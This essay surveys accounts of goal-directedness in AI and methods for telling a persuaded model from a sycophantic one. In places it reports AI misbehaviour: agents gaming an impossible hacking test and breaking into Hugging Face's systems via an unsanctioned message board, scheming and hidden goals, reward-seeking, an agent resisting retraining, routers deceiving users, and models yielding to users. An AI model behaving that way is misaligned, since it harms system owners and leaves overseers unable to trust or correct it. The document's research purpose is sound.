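In one experiment, Marks and colleagues used a text in which a user gives the Assistant either a pleasant maths problem or a request for help with poisoning a city's water, depending on a coin toss. The text stopped just before the result of the toss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with the result that led to the maths problem 88% of the time, and with the result that led to the poisoning request 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the text, the network typically gave the two results about equal probability before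 post-training. The missing word was part of the user's message, so the Assistant wasn't speaking. The network may share the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits may affect what the network writes for other speakers. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment shows which explanation is right.

### An assistant that keeps people talking

Between the two extremes, Marks and colleagues describe a network with a simple mechanism, a router, that selects which character to present. Suppose a company trains an assistant to keep users engaged. The network might learn to switch characters whenever a user starts to lose interest, from a patient tutor to a joker to a sympathetic friend, until the user stays. This could work even if none of the characters cares how long the conversation lasts.

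To test for a goal on a trajectory-based account, an investigator would start conversations with many different users and interfere with them, for example by forcing the network back to a character that the user found dull. If the network kept switching to another character that held the user's attention, its paths would converge on long conversations, and the network, including its router, would have that goal. The tutor alone would fail the test, because it would let a bored user leave if the investigator prevented any change of character.

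An attributed-desire account is more likely to attribute the goals to the characters. The tutor's replies make sense if the tutor wants the user to understand fractions, and the joker's make sense if the joker wants a laugh. A representationalist would also examine the router. If it only reacts to short replies by changing character, it may contain nothing that represents the user staying, in which case nothing in the system wants the user to stay. An interpretationist might attribute a very thin desire to the network, as Dennett did with the thermostat. That would help her predict when the character will change, but it would help very little in predicting what the next character will write.

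The two results are compatible if things of different sizes can have goals. *Mind Everywhere* defines simple goal-directedness by persistence and plasticity, and on its account a cell, a person and a social group can all be agents. A collection of parts is an agent if the parts work together well enough to achieve goals on a different scale from their own.

An investigator who studied only the characters would miss the pull towards long conversations. Marks and colleagues expect a router's goal to be fairly predictable, since a simple mechanism will probably reflect what post-training rewarded and may stop working in unfamiliar situations. But they show that a router could deceive people without any character lying. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network can usually present Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and switch to Bob when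 someone mentions those games. Bob's knowledge ends in 2020, so he is telling the truth when he says he doesn't know who won.

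## What difference does the choice of account make to alignment?

Alignment researchers ask whether a system has goals mainly because they want to know whether it will be safe. Adam Shimi, one of these researchers, once argued that the definition of goal-directedness should therefore depend only on what a system does, since safety depends only on that. He counted two systems as equally goal-directed if they would behave identically in every possible situation, even if one was a huge table of stored responses and the other had a small person inside working the controls.

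One critic compared goals to anger. People want to know whether someone is angry partly because angry people are more likely to throw a punch, but nobody defines anger as punching, since boxers punch without being angry and most angry people don't punch anyone. Shimi replied that if someone pretending to be angry would act exactly like an angry person in every situation, the pretence would not affect predictions about punches. The critic doubted that anyone would ever meet such a case among intelligent systems. In practice, investigators see a system in a small sample of situations, and knowing what goes on inside it helps them predict how it will behave in others. For example, AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at Go, searches through many possible games before it moves, but one of its networks can play well without searching. Someone who only watched games would find it hard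 to tell the full program from the network alone, but knowing which one was playing would help them predict how it would handle an unfamiliar position.

Another critic objected to the inference itself, arguing that researchers don't have to define goals by behaviour just because goals cause it. Doctors, for instance, define influenza by the virus, even though whether a patient infects other people depends on coughs and sneezes. The critic added that alignment also needs an account of what people want, since the point is to build AI that does what they want.

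In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi accepted that the only practical way to predict what a system will do is probably to examine its structure. But he thought researchers should first work out which behaviour to worry about, since even a structural definition would have to pick out systems that behave in a certain way. The remaining dispute is over whether inner structure is evidence of a goal or part of what a goal is.

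The choice of account matters less for safety than it seems to. A chess computer that always gets its queen out early will do so whether or not anything inside it represents that aim, and an inner state that wouldn't affect a system's actions in any situation can't hurt anybody. The accounts differ more in practice, because they lead investigators to collect different evidence and extrapolate from it differently.

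### Clean and messy goals

How well a goal predicts behaviour in new situations depends partly on how the system works. Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, imagines two extremes. In a clean system, one part (the "goal slot") specifies the goal, and the rest uses a model of the world and reasoning about means to pursue whatever goal is in the slot. In a messy system, the apparent goal emerges from a mix of habits, impulses and local desires, and there is no sharp line between what the system wants, what it believes and what it is good at.

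Carlsmith relates this to the word "sphex-ish", which comes from a wasp whose purposeful-looking routine breaks down when someone interferes with it. A sphex-ish system relies on brittle rules that stop serving its apparent goal when circumstances change slightly. He puts people somewhere in the middle. They can often do an unfamiliar task decently on the first try, but they also take a cookie as they pass the jar without deciding to.

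Training can push a system toward explicit reasoning, which helps it cope with very different environments, or toward rules of thumb, which help it act quickly in a narrow range of them. A bond trader with good instincts will often beat a colleague who reasons out every trade, but those instincts may fail in the cryptocurrency market.

On a trajectory-based account, an investigator can measure how brittle a system is without knowing whether it has a goal slot. An interpretationist can attribute the same desire to a clean system and a messy one if it predicts both well. The difference between clean and messy systems matters most to a representationalist, who might find that a clean system has a single state to call the desire and a messy one has only fragments. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes a vocabulary that would suit the fragments. A cognitive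 pattern is a computation inside a model that influences its actions and that particular contexts can activate, such as a rule for grabbing litter when some comes into view. A model can have many such patterns without an overall goal.

Some researchers expect incoherent systems to become more coherent as they improve, because incoherence leads to losses. An agent with cyclic preferences, for example, will pay a small fee for each swap and end up with what it had at the start. If preferences are only a summary of choices, this argument fails, because an observer can always say that the agent enjoyed going round in a circle. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* replies that the argument constrains behaviour and inner preferences taken together. An agent that counts the fees as a loss has a reason to stop, however an observer might interpret its choices.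 The choice of account therefore determines whether we should expect any pressure towards coherence.

### Harm without desires

A system doesn't need desires to do harm. One of Shimi's critics compared dangerous AI to nuclear weapons, which can make large, irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to stop them. Salvaggio (2026) similarly argues in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'* that a language model has acted in the world when its text opens an application or runs code, whether or not it intended anything.

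A forecast of scheming relies on the attribution of beliefs and desires much more heavily than a forecast of accidents does. A schemer, in Carlsmith's sense, behaves well in training because it has calculated that this will help it gain power later. Its good behaviour has to depend on that calculation, and it has to be ready to stop behaving well when its plan requires it. A model could be helpful mostly through good habits, but habits alone could not make it a schemer. Carlsmith's extreme example is AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game StarCraft. AlphaStar adapts its play in order to win, but it would have to be far more goal-directed to play well as part of a long-term plan for something else.

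Power-seeking falls between the two accounts. Taylor (2026) argues in *Misguided power-seeking* that a model may acquire a tendency to seek power that isn't a means to anything, either from reinforcement learning or from the character it plays. If the model is also very good at hacking but very bad at strategy, it could skilfully carry out dangerous steps in a hopeless plan. Taylor expects this danger to arrive before the danger from rational power-seeking. If that is right, it isn't very reassuring that a sensible agent would wait until it could win.

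In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful about the gap between motives and behaviour. He argues that an AI system with alien motives can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. If so, developers would not need to know a model's exact motives, but they would need to know how it behaves in the situations where it could do the most damage, which are also the most dangerous to stage for real.

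### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a days-long hack that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. A contractor for Redwood Research took part in the investigation.

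Cheung retells the findings in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible by mistake. OpenAI had trained the agents to be very persistent, so those with impossible tasks kept looking for a way to cheat. One agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help where other agents might find it. The request grew into a message board, and about 1,200 agents ended up on it.

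On a trajectory-based account, this is a striking case of persistence, because the agents met an obstacle that ordinary effort couldn't overcome and found ways around it that nobody had shown them. It is less clear from their paths what they were directed at. They were willing to cheat, so their target seems not to have been solving the tasks as intended, but their behavior fits both passing the test and getting a high score. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher whom Salvaggio quotes, believes the break-in was part of a general strategy to understand how the models would be graded.

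An investigator who attributes beliefs and desires would try to distinguish these possibilities by changing what the agents believed. In a sealed copy of the test, she could convince some agents that nobody would record their scores. If they gave up on impossible tasks, the score had probably mattered to them. If they carried on as before, a better explanation would be a trained habit of persisting or a goal that nobody had considered.

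Many commentators have used much stronger language. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) says that during that summer, groups of agents debated, chose leaders, investigated their own mortality and sacrificed themselves for others. The blog post *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) says the incident matched people's predictions even more closely than its author had thought possible. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, whom Cheung quotes, concludes that AI can have wants of the kind people were worried about, though he uses "want" to mean only "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims".

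The incident supports Gowers's modest claim well, but it is weaker evidence for the richer descriptions. Language models imitate how people write, so what the agents did after a message appeared on the board is better evidence of their aims than the words in the message.

The philosopher Raphaël Millière defends descriptions in terms of beliefs and desires because they compress behaviour and imply testable counterfactuals. "The agents wanted to pass and believed that their tasks were impossible" is much shorter than a log of thousands of commands. It also implies that agents with solvable tasks would have been less likely to cheat, and that an agent that wrongly believed its task was impossible would have started looking for another way to pass.

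Salvaggio argues that such talk hides human decisions. He says he often asks what a model is trying to do, but he objects to what he calls the radical intentionalist stance, which treats the answer as the only explanation worth pursuing. He thinks this stance shifts accountability from the people who design a system to the system itself, and encourages governments to regulate products rather than companies. In the Hugging Face case, people trained the agents to persist, chose a test with many impossible tasks and built the environment the agents escaped from.

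These decisions also have testable counterfactuals. If OpenAI had removed the impossible tasks, for example, the agents might never have started looking for ways to cheat. Salvaggio's criticism is fair to make of any history of the incident that begins with what the agents wanted. It doesn't undermine Millière's defence, because we can still predict what a system does from a desire that people trained into it. Nobody at OpenAI designed the message board, and someone who knew only the purpose of the test would have been unlikely to predict it. Salvaggio himself rejects a strict design stance that treats a language model as completely predictable.

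### Different goals, same means

Agents whose task was to pass a test went looking for allies and for access to another company's systems. A common explanation is instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same means are useful for a wide range of goals. These means include staying in existence, keeping one's goals, improving oneself and acquiring resources. The reference article *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a huge alien machine strung with superconducting cables. People who found it could tell that someone had built it for a purpose without knowing the purpose, because such cables would be useful for so many different ones.

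A small calculation shows why the thesis is attractive. Suppose an agent can let someone switch it off, or keep running and bring about any one of nine other outcomes. If its goal gives each of the ten outcomes an independent random value, being switched off will be best for only one goal in ten. The other nine give the agent a reason to keep running. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study the thesis and found that instrumental rationality biases an agent's choices even if its desires are randomly selected.

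But the size of such a bias depends on how the goals are distributed. If the nine other outcomes are so alike that they are equally good under every goal, being switched off is best under half of all goals. Training doesn't produce goals at random either. Developers who reward a model for accepting shutdown are trying to produce one of the goals that are rare in the calculation.

The instrumental convergence thesis needs more than a trajectory-based account can provide. A ball's trajectory reliably ends at the bottom of a bowl, but the ball does nothing to protect the bowl. If a system has resisted being switched off, an observer can use its past trajectories to predict that it will resist again in similar circumstances. But the thesis predicts resistance even from a system that nobody has yet tried to switch off. That prediction comes from attributing to the system a goal, a belief that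 being off would frustrate the goal, and an ability to plan to prevent this. Carlsmith also holds that talk of convergent means requires goals in a sense that permits predictions about strategic reasoning. Both interpretationists and representationalists can make these attributions, so the thesis doesn't depend on finding a goal inside the network.

*Against Instrumental Convergence* accepts that agents which maximise simple utility functions would mostly pursue instrumental goals such as self-preservation, but denies that most possible minds are like that. A messy system that helps users out of habit may have no goal stable enough to make self-preservation useful.

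Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further and argues that people have used the term "instrumental convergence" so loosely that it may never have yielded a real prediction. Arepo suspects that no definition could fix the problem. Even on the most charitable interpretation, Arepo finds the idea a poor guide to how AI systems behave, and says that other sweeping predictions made before there was any evidence have rarely come true. Arepo also criticises its use to explain the Hugging Face attack, and worries that scenarios based on it encourage warlike and nationalistic attitudes.

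Defenders have a good reply to the charge of incoherence, which is to define the thesis as the claim that the sub-goals useful for one goal overlap heavily with those useful for others. This claim has content because we can imagine a world where it is false and every goal needs entirely different steps. Defenders can add that general intelligence would hardly be possible in such a world, because nothing learned in pursuing one goal would help with another. Gallow's work also suggests that the thesis is clear enough to study mathematically.

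These replies mostly don't answer Arepo's complaint about prediction. The fact that different goals share useful means doesn't show that a particular trained model will notice those means or care about them. In the Hugging Face case, agents with any of several goals might have wanted more access, but so might agents with the kind of aimless power-seeking Taylor describes. To tell the two apart, an investigator could make extra access useless for the task and see whether the agents still tried to get it.

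### General aims or narrow habits

Training can give a model a general aim or a collection of habits, and recent studies have found both. People can use a general aim to predict what the model will do in new situations, but with habits they have to find out which situations trigger each one.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) experimented on older versions of Claude. When they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

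The last result is what we would expect from a narrow habit, and someone who looked only at the test score would have missed it. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two documents, both from Anthropic, are compatible because training can instil something general even though ordinary methods often don't.

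Researchers outside Anthropic have found similar evidence. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, aimed at traits such as truthfulness, broadly improved results on alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, using their own scenarios. The model improved in areas the training hadn't covered, and it became harder to corrupt by asking it to play a bad character. The effects were much weaker in other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data weren't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

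The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a method from population genetics to predict how a behaviour spreads during reinforcement learning, based on how common it is beforehand and how strongly the reward favours it. The method also predicts that average reward will rise fastest while a model's attempts at the same task still earn very different scores. With one constant fitted to a single training run, the predicted gains in reward across 318 runs had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

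A behaviour that is rare at the start of training can still become common, because growth compounds. A behaviour that starts in one attempt in a thousand will appear in about half of attempts after a hundred batches if its odds double every ten batches.

This method can work without any mention of goals. But it leaves open whether the behaviour that spreads is a habit tied to one kind of task or a strategy that works in many. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common. The framework predicts that with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

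A simplified example shows the reasoning. Suppose a habit works only on one kind of task, and its odds double with every 10 batches of that task. A general strategy is less effective, so its odds double only every 20 batches, but it works on every kind. Developers have 200 batches to divide equally between the kinds of task:

| Kinds of task | Batches of each kind | Doublings for the habit | Doublings for the general strategy |
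|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 | 10 |

*Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a toy model, in which sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at the start. This is a problem for developers because varied training is also the obvious way to replace brittle habits with a general aim, but that aim may be the wrong one.

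*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes sandboxes in which an automated scorer checks only whether an agent completed its task. An agent that stops because the next step would be wrong earns nothing, even if people would have approved of its stopping. This kind of selection favours agents that persist in every situation, including those in which people would want them to give up.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew during the training of OpenAI's o3, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such increase in a similar experiment on Olmo 3, an open model. The two training runs differed in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

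### Looking for a hidden goal

In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) wants an assistant that could answer questions such as whether a model has an objective it wouldn't admit to. The assistant would first have to make the question testable, and the accounts suggest different tests.

On a trajectory-based account, a hidden goal is an outcome that a model keeps reaching across many tasks even though its instructions don't explain why. This definition is poorly suited to detecting a goal that the model is currently pursuing by waiting. A commenter on Shimi's restatement pointed out that a goal-directed system could temporarily behave in any way to deceive people. Shimi replied that the system would eventually have to behave in a goal-directed way to achieve its goal. That is true, but overseers need to find the goal before then.

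An attributed-desire account suggests a way to detect a hidden objective earlier. If a model behaves well only because it believes it would otherwise get caught, its behaviour should change when that belief does. This test applies the method of Højmark and colleagues to a different belief and has the same weakness, since a capable model may notice the manipulation. A representationalist would also search the model's activations for the hidden objective, but would need some idea of what to search for.

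If goal-directedness is messy, a model's hidden goal may show in the quality of its work. Carlsmith imagines two equally able people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Bob will probably do the job worse, because his compassion distracts him and makes him gentler with the animals than the job requires. A model that performed its training tasks only as a means to something else might have similar trouble. A model with a clean goal slot would perform the tasks equally well whether it valued them for their own sake or as a means, so its performance would not reveal a hidden goal.

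Auditors have had limited success so far. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, cite a finding that the auditing systems developers use largely fail against models deliberately hardened against them. Rosu and Wang trained a language model to investigate other models with hidden behaviours planted in their instructions. When they rewarded it for alarming findings, it learned to fabricate them. They got better results by comparing pairs of investigations and including many models with no hidden behaviours. The small model they trained this way matched a much larger one overall and rarely raised false alarms.

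The manufactured findings show a risk in attributing desires to AI systems. An auditor who looks hard enough for a hidden goal can usually interpret the system's behaviour as serving one.

### Changing a goal

If a model has a clean goal slot, developers could in principle fix a bad goal by changing one small part to redirect the whole system, as in Flint's retargetable systems. But a small accidental change during training could also turn all of the model's abilities towards something harmful. Carlsmith expects a messy system to be harder to redirect, whether towards harm or away from it. Training would have to alter many of its habits, tastes and patterns of attention to make it a schemer, and developers would have to do much the same to correct it.

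The accounts also differ on when developers have succeeded in changing a model's goal. On a trajectory-based account, they have succeeded once the model's paths converge on the new outcome from many starting points and after many disturbances. On an account based on attributed desires, they would also need to ask whether the model has merely learned what they want to see. They would repeat the tests after giving the model reason to believe that nobody was checking and that no further training was planned.

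The model might also resist having its goal changed. Preserving one's goals is on the usual list of convergent means, because an agent with a new goal will no longer work towards the old one. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that it doesn't belong on the list. Instrumental convergence concerns the choice of means, so it gives no grounds for calling a change of ends irrational. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. Similarly, a man who has lost interest in running a marathon isn't being irrational when he skips his training.

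The argument is convincing for a goal that fades, but it seems weaker when the agent can foresee the change. Suppose a coding agent wants a program to be working next year and expects that retraining would make it neglect the program. Its current goal then gives it a reason to prevent the retraining. Whether it acts on that reason depends on whether it plans that far ahead and counts its own future work among the things the program needs. An agent with only a strong habit of getting tests to pass would probably do neither, so its developers could retrain it without resistance.

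## How can a model that has been persuaded be told from one that is complying?

People who want a model to do something different usually argue with it rather than retrain it. Suppose a coding agent attributes a bug to the file that reads dates, and its user says the bug is in the file that handles time zones. The agent agrees and starts editing the time-zone file. Its reply could be the same whether the user gave it a good reason or only sounded sure.

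Social psychologists drew a similar distinction for people in the 1950s. Someone under informational influence treats another person's judgement as evidence about the world, while someone under normative influence goes along with it to fit in. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) draw a parallel with language models that give way to users.

The difference matters to the user, because a model's agreement is informative only if the model would have been less likely to agree with a mistake. Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove a related result in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. If a chatbot chooses examples to fit what its user already believes, a user who takes them as independent evidence grows more confident but on average gets no closer to the truth. In their experiment, people tried to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which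 was that all the numbers are even. Of those given randomly chosen examples, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot.

### Judging an update by what supported it

Sycophancy is giving a user's view more weight than the support for it deserves. A change of answer is a warranted update if the evidence and arguments available at the time justify it, whether or not the new answer is correct. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) defends this standard on the ground that the right answer isn't available to a model when it responds. A doctor who changes a diagnosis because of a credible laboratory result has reasoned well, even if the laboratory turns out to have mixed up the samples. Changing it because the patient started shouting would be bad reasoning even if the patient turned out to be right.

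*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an answer key to classify a model's changes of answer. Dropping a correct answer when a user merely objects counts as "unsupported yielding", and correcting a wrong answer after seeing evidence counts as "rational updating". This is easy to score, but it leaves out cases where a model moves from a wrong answer to the right one because a user insisted.

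The answer key can also make an update look better supported than it was. In one example, a model says that Tchaikovsky composed "Violin Concerto No. 1". It then reads a note saying that Max Bruch's Violin Concerto No. 1 is very popular, and changes its answer to Bruch, which matches the key. But Prokofiev and Shostakovich also each wrote a Violin Concerto No. 1, so the note only weakly supports the change.

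The definition of sycophancy doesn't specify a motive. A model may overrate a user's opinion because it wants approval, or because it is gullible and treats any confident statement as strong evidence. A gullible model has been persuaded, but on too little evidence. Whether an update was warranted is therefore a separate question from what caused it.

### How far a report should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives a standard for simple cases. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a model is 90% sure of A. A user who is right about such questions 70% of the time says that the answer is B. Either B is correct and the user is right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, or A is correct and the user is wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The probability of B should therefore rise from 10% to about 21%:

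P(B | user says B) = 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27) ≈ 0.21

If the report comes instead from a source that is right 95% of the time, B should rise to about 68%:

P(B | source says B) = 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045) ≈ 0.68

The model is justified in changing its answer to B after the source's report but not after the user's. The user's report should still make it less sure of A.

How much a report should count depends on how sure the model was beforehand. If it had been only 60% sure of A, the same user's report would have raised the probability of B to about 61%, so changing the answer would have been warranted. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish a "flip", in which a model abandons an answer it can reliably work out, from "deference", in which it follows the user on a problem it can't solve. Deference may be reasonable if the user has a good record.

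Repeating a claim should count for very little. A model that treats each repetition as a new report will give in to any user who repeats a claim enough times. If three users, each right 70% of the time, independently say B, the model's probability for B should rise to about 59%. If one such user says B three times, it should stay at about 21%, because someone who has said B once will probably say it again whether or not it is true.

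### Turning the standard into a measure

In a real conversation, nobody knows most of these numbers. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, get round this by asking the model for them. Their questions concern matters such as whether an action is morally acceptable or how a negotiation will end. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model how likely an outcome X is.
2. Ask how likely a piece of evidence E would be if X were true, and if X were false.
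3. Use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely X should be given E.
4. Ask the model directly how likely X is given E. Do this once with nobody's opinion in the prompt, once with a named stranger who believes X, and once with a user who believes X.

Suppose a model assigns X a probability of 40%, and assigns E a probability of 60% if X is true and 30% if X is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability of X given E should then be 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.18), or about 57%. If the model's answer is 60% when nobody gives an opinion and 80% when the user expresses a belief in X, its error has grown from 3 percentage points to 23. The method compares the model's answers only with one another, so it works on questions with no answer key, such as moral ones.

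Atwell and colleagues also measure, in log-odds, how far the stated probability moves. GPT-4o-mini moved by 0.40 towards the user's opinion, about the distance from 50% to 60%, but it also moved by 0.32 when a stranger held the same opinion. Llama 3.2 3B moved by 0.55 towards the user's opinion and slightly away from the stranger's. Without the stranger as a control, the two models would have looked fairly similar.

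When a model has responded too weakly to the evidence, sycophancy can accidentally reduce its error by moving it closer to the Bayesian answer. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the user's opinion raised the error by 0.032 where the model had overreacted to the evidence and lowered it by 0.091 where it had underreacted. Over all cases, the error changed by only 0.004, so a small average change doesn't prove that a model resists its users.

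The error measure has a weakness because the Bayesian answer in step 3 accounts for the evidence E but not the user's opinion. A model that started at the right probability would be marked down for giving that opinion any weight, even though a reasonably reliable user deserves some. The comparison with a stranger helps only if the user and the stranger are equally likely to be right. A user asking about her own country's customs probably knows more than a stranger, so the model may be right to move further towards her opinion.

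The method also can't reveal what the model privately thinks, if it thinks anything. Atwell and colleagues use "belief" only for the probabilities a model states, so a model that answers 80% to please its user gets the same score as one that has been persuaded.

### Why arguments are harder to judge than reports

The source of a report has a track record, at least in principle, but an argument has no stated reliability. To apply Bayes' rule to an argument, one would need to know how likely someone would be to produce an argument this convincing if its conclusion were false, and a skilled arguer can produce one for almost any conclusion.

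Some good arguments contain no new evidence. Suppose a weak model answers that 91 is prime, and a user points out that 7 × 13 = 91. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would already have known this, so Bayes' rule doesn't describe how the model learns it. The model should still change its answer at once, however reliable the user has been, because it can check the multiplication itself. When an argument persuades a model, the reasons should have the same effect whoever gives them. Investigators can test this by changing the reasons while keeping the person and tone the same, or by changing the person or tone while keeping the reasons the same.

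Any such test needs a baseline, because models sometimes change their answers when asked again. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replay each conversation with the user's objection deleted and everything else identical. On the harder arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers when the user had not objected.

### Changing the argument

An investigator can replace a sound argument with an unsound one of the same tone and length. The user might tell the weak model that 91 isn't prime because 7 × 13 = 91, or say just as confidently that it isn't prime because 9 and 1 add up to an even number. A model that responds to reasons should change its answer much more often after the first argument. *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version of this test, in which one model tried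 to convince another in a debate, sometimes with logical reasoning and sometimes with fallacies.

The arguments being compared have to match in length, because length alone can change a model's answer. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, found that the small model Qwen3.5-4B abandoned 61% of its correct answers after a one-sentence argument for a wrong one, and 72% after a ten-sentence argument. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) uses two further controls, a generic explanation with no specific content and an explanation for a different question. If these change a model's answers as often as a relevant argument does, the model is responding to the presence of an explanation, not its content.

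The two arguments should also have the same conclusion, which restricts the choice of questions. A sound argument has true premises and valid steps, so its conclusion must be true. In *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), models argued for false claims, and an automated judge rated only 25% of DeepSeek-V3's arguments and 9% of GPT-4's as logically sound. The cleanest comparison is therefore to take a question the model gets wrong and give the model good and bad arguments for the right answer.

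That comparison can mislead, because a bad argument may prompt the model to check its work and find the right answer for itself, as Huang and Zhang saw one model do under pressure. The investigator should therefore also try bad arguments against correct answers. If a user says that 97 isn't prime because 9 and 7 add up to an even number, a model that checks its work will keep its answer instead of dropping it as a complying model would.

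Another test is to argue for one side and then the other in the same conversation. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) describes a way to produce the arguments, by having a model write a two-sentence case for an answer and another against it. By Bayes' rule, the order of the two cases shouldn't affect the final answer of the model being tested, but a model that complies will tend to finish on whichever side the user took last. Presenting only one case is less revealing, because a fair judge might also lean towards the only side it had heard.

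The investigator can also separate the user's opinion from the argument, by having a user say "I think it's A, but here is the best case for B". If the case for B is strong enough to justify a change, and the case for A is equally good, the predictions are:

| The user believes | The user's argument supports | A persuaded model answers | A complying model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | B | B |
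| A | B | B | A |
| B | A | A | B |

Nearly all ordinary conversations belong in the top row, where persuaded and complying models give the same answer. In the other rows, the prediction for the persuaded model is only approximate, because a user who rejects her own argument gives the model some reason to doubt that argument.

### Removing the audience

A model that agrees in order to please the user has less reason to agree if the user will never see the answer. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see their answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both cases, they told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness. They also checked that the models understood who would see the answer, since otherwise finding no difference would be uninformative. The audience made little difference to the models' answers.

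This test detects only compliance that depends on who is watching. A model that has learned to agree with users habitually will probably do so in private too. If a model gives the same answer in private, that is evidence that it wasn't trying to please this particular user, but it doesn't show that the argument persuaded the model.

Other researchers have removed more of the social setting. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, compare how a model responds to an opposing argument in a user's reply with how it judges the same argument side by side with its own. Nikeghbal and colleagues present the argument without saying that anybody believes it. These designs are closer to how people use models as critics and judges of text. But they change who makes the argument as well as who hears the answer, so a difference in results is harder to attribute to the audience.

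### Following the change further

If an argument has changed what a model believes, the change should carry over to related questions. A model that accepts that 91 is 7 × 13 should also say that 182 is divisible by 7 and leave 91 out of a list of primes. If the coding agent has been persuaded, it should expect tests that don't involve time zones to pass, and look in the time-zone file first when a similar fault appears. If it tells the user she is right but keeps editing the date file, it has probably only said what she wanted to hear.

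Models sometimes fail to draw conclusions even from their own answers, so a model that gives a new answer after an argument but gets related questions wrong may have been persuaded or may only be complying. A good control is to ask the same related questions in runs where the model reached the new answer without help. If it gets them right in those runs and wrong after the argument, the argument probably changed only what it said.

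A real change of mind should also last. Friedman and Duede's defence lawyer assumes that her client is innocent only while she is in court, so she hasn't come to believe it. But a new conversation is a poor test for most language models, because it doesn't contain the argument, so even a persuaded model would go back to its old answer. The investigator can instead leave the argument in the conversation and delete the user's statement of what she believes, or have the user withdraw her opinion without giving a reason. If the model promptly returns to its old answer, it had changed that answer because of her opinion rather than the argument.

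Some concessions don't last even while the user keeps pushing. Yang and colleagues had users press the same claim three times. Models endorsed the claim at some point in 16.5% of conversations, but only 13.2% of conversations ended with the model endorsing it.

An investigator can also ask the model which premise persuaded it. A persuaded model should be able to name one that supports the new answer, whereas a complying model may only repeat the conclusion or praise the user's point. But models can give plausible reasons that had no effect on their answer. Kim and Khashabi noticed that the models in their study seldom apologised when they gave way, and instead changed or dropped their original reasoning to fit the user's answer. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro had to say whether one place was south of another. In seven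 of ten attempts, it reasoned correctly until the last step and then gave the wrong answer.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) scores a model's reasoning and its answer separately, so an answer that gives in to the user still counts against the model even if the reasoning looks clean. The model's explanation is better used as a prediction. If the model says that the multiplication convinced it, the investigator can rerun the conversation without the multiplication. If the explanation is right, the model should then keep its original answer, unless it finds another reason to change it.

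### Agreement as a target or as a way to please

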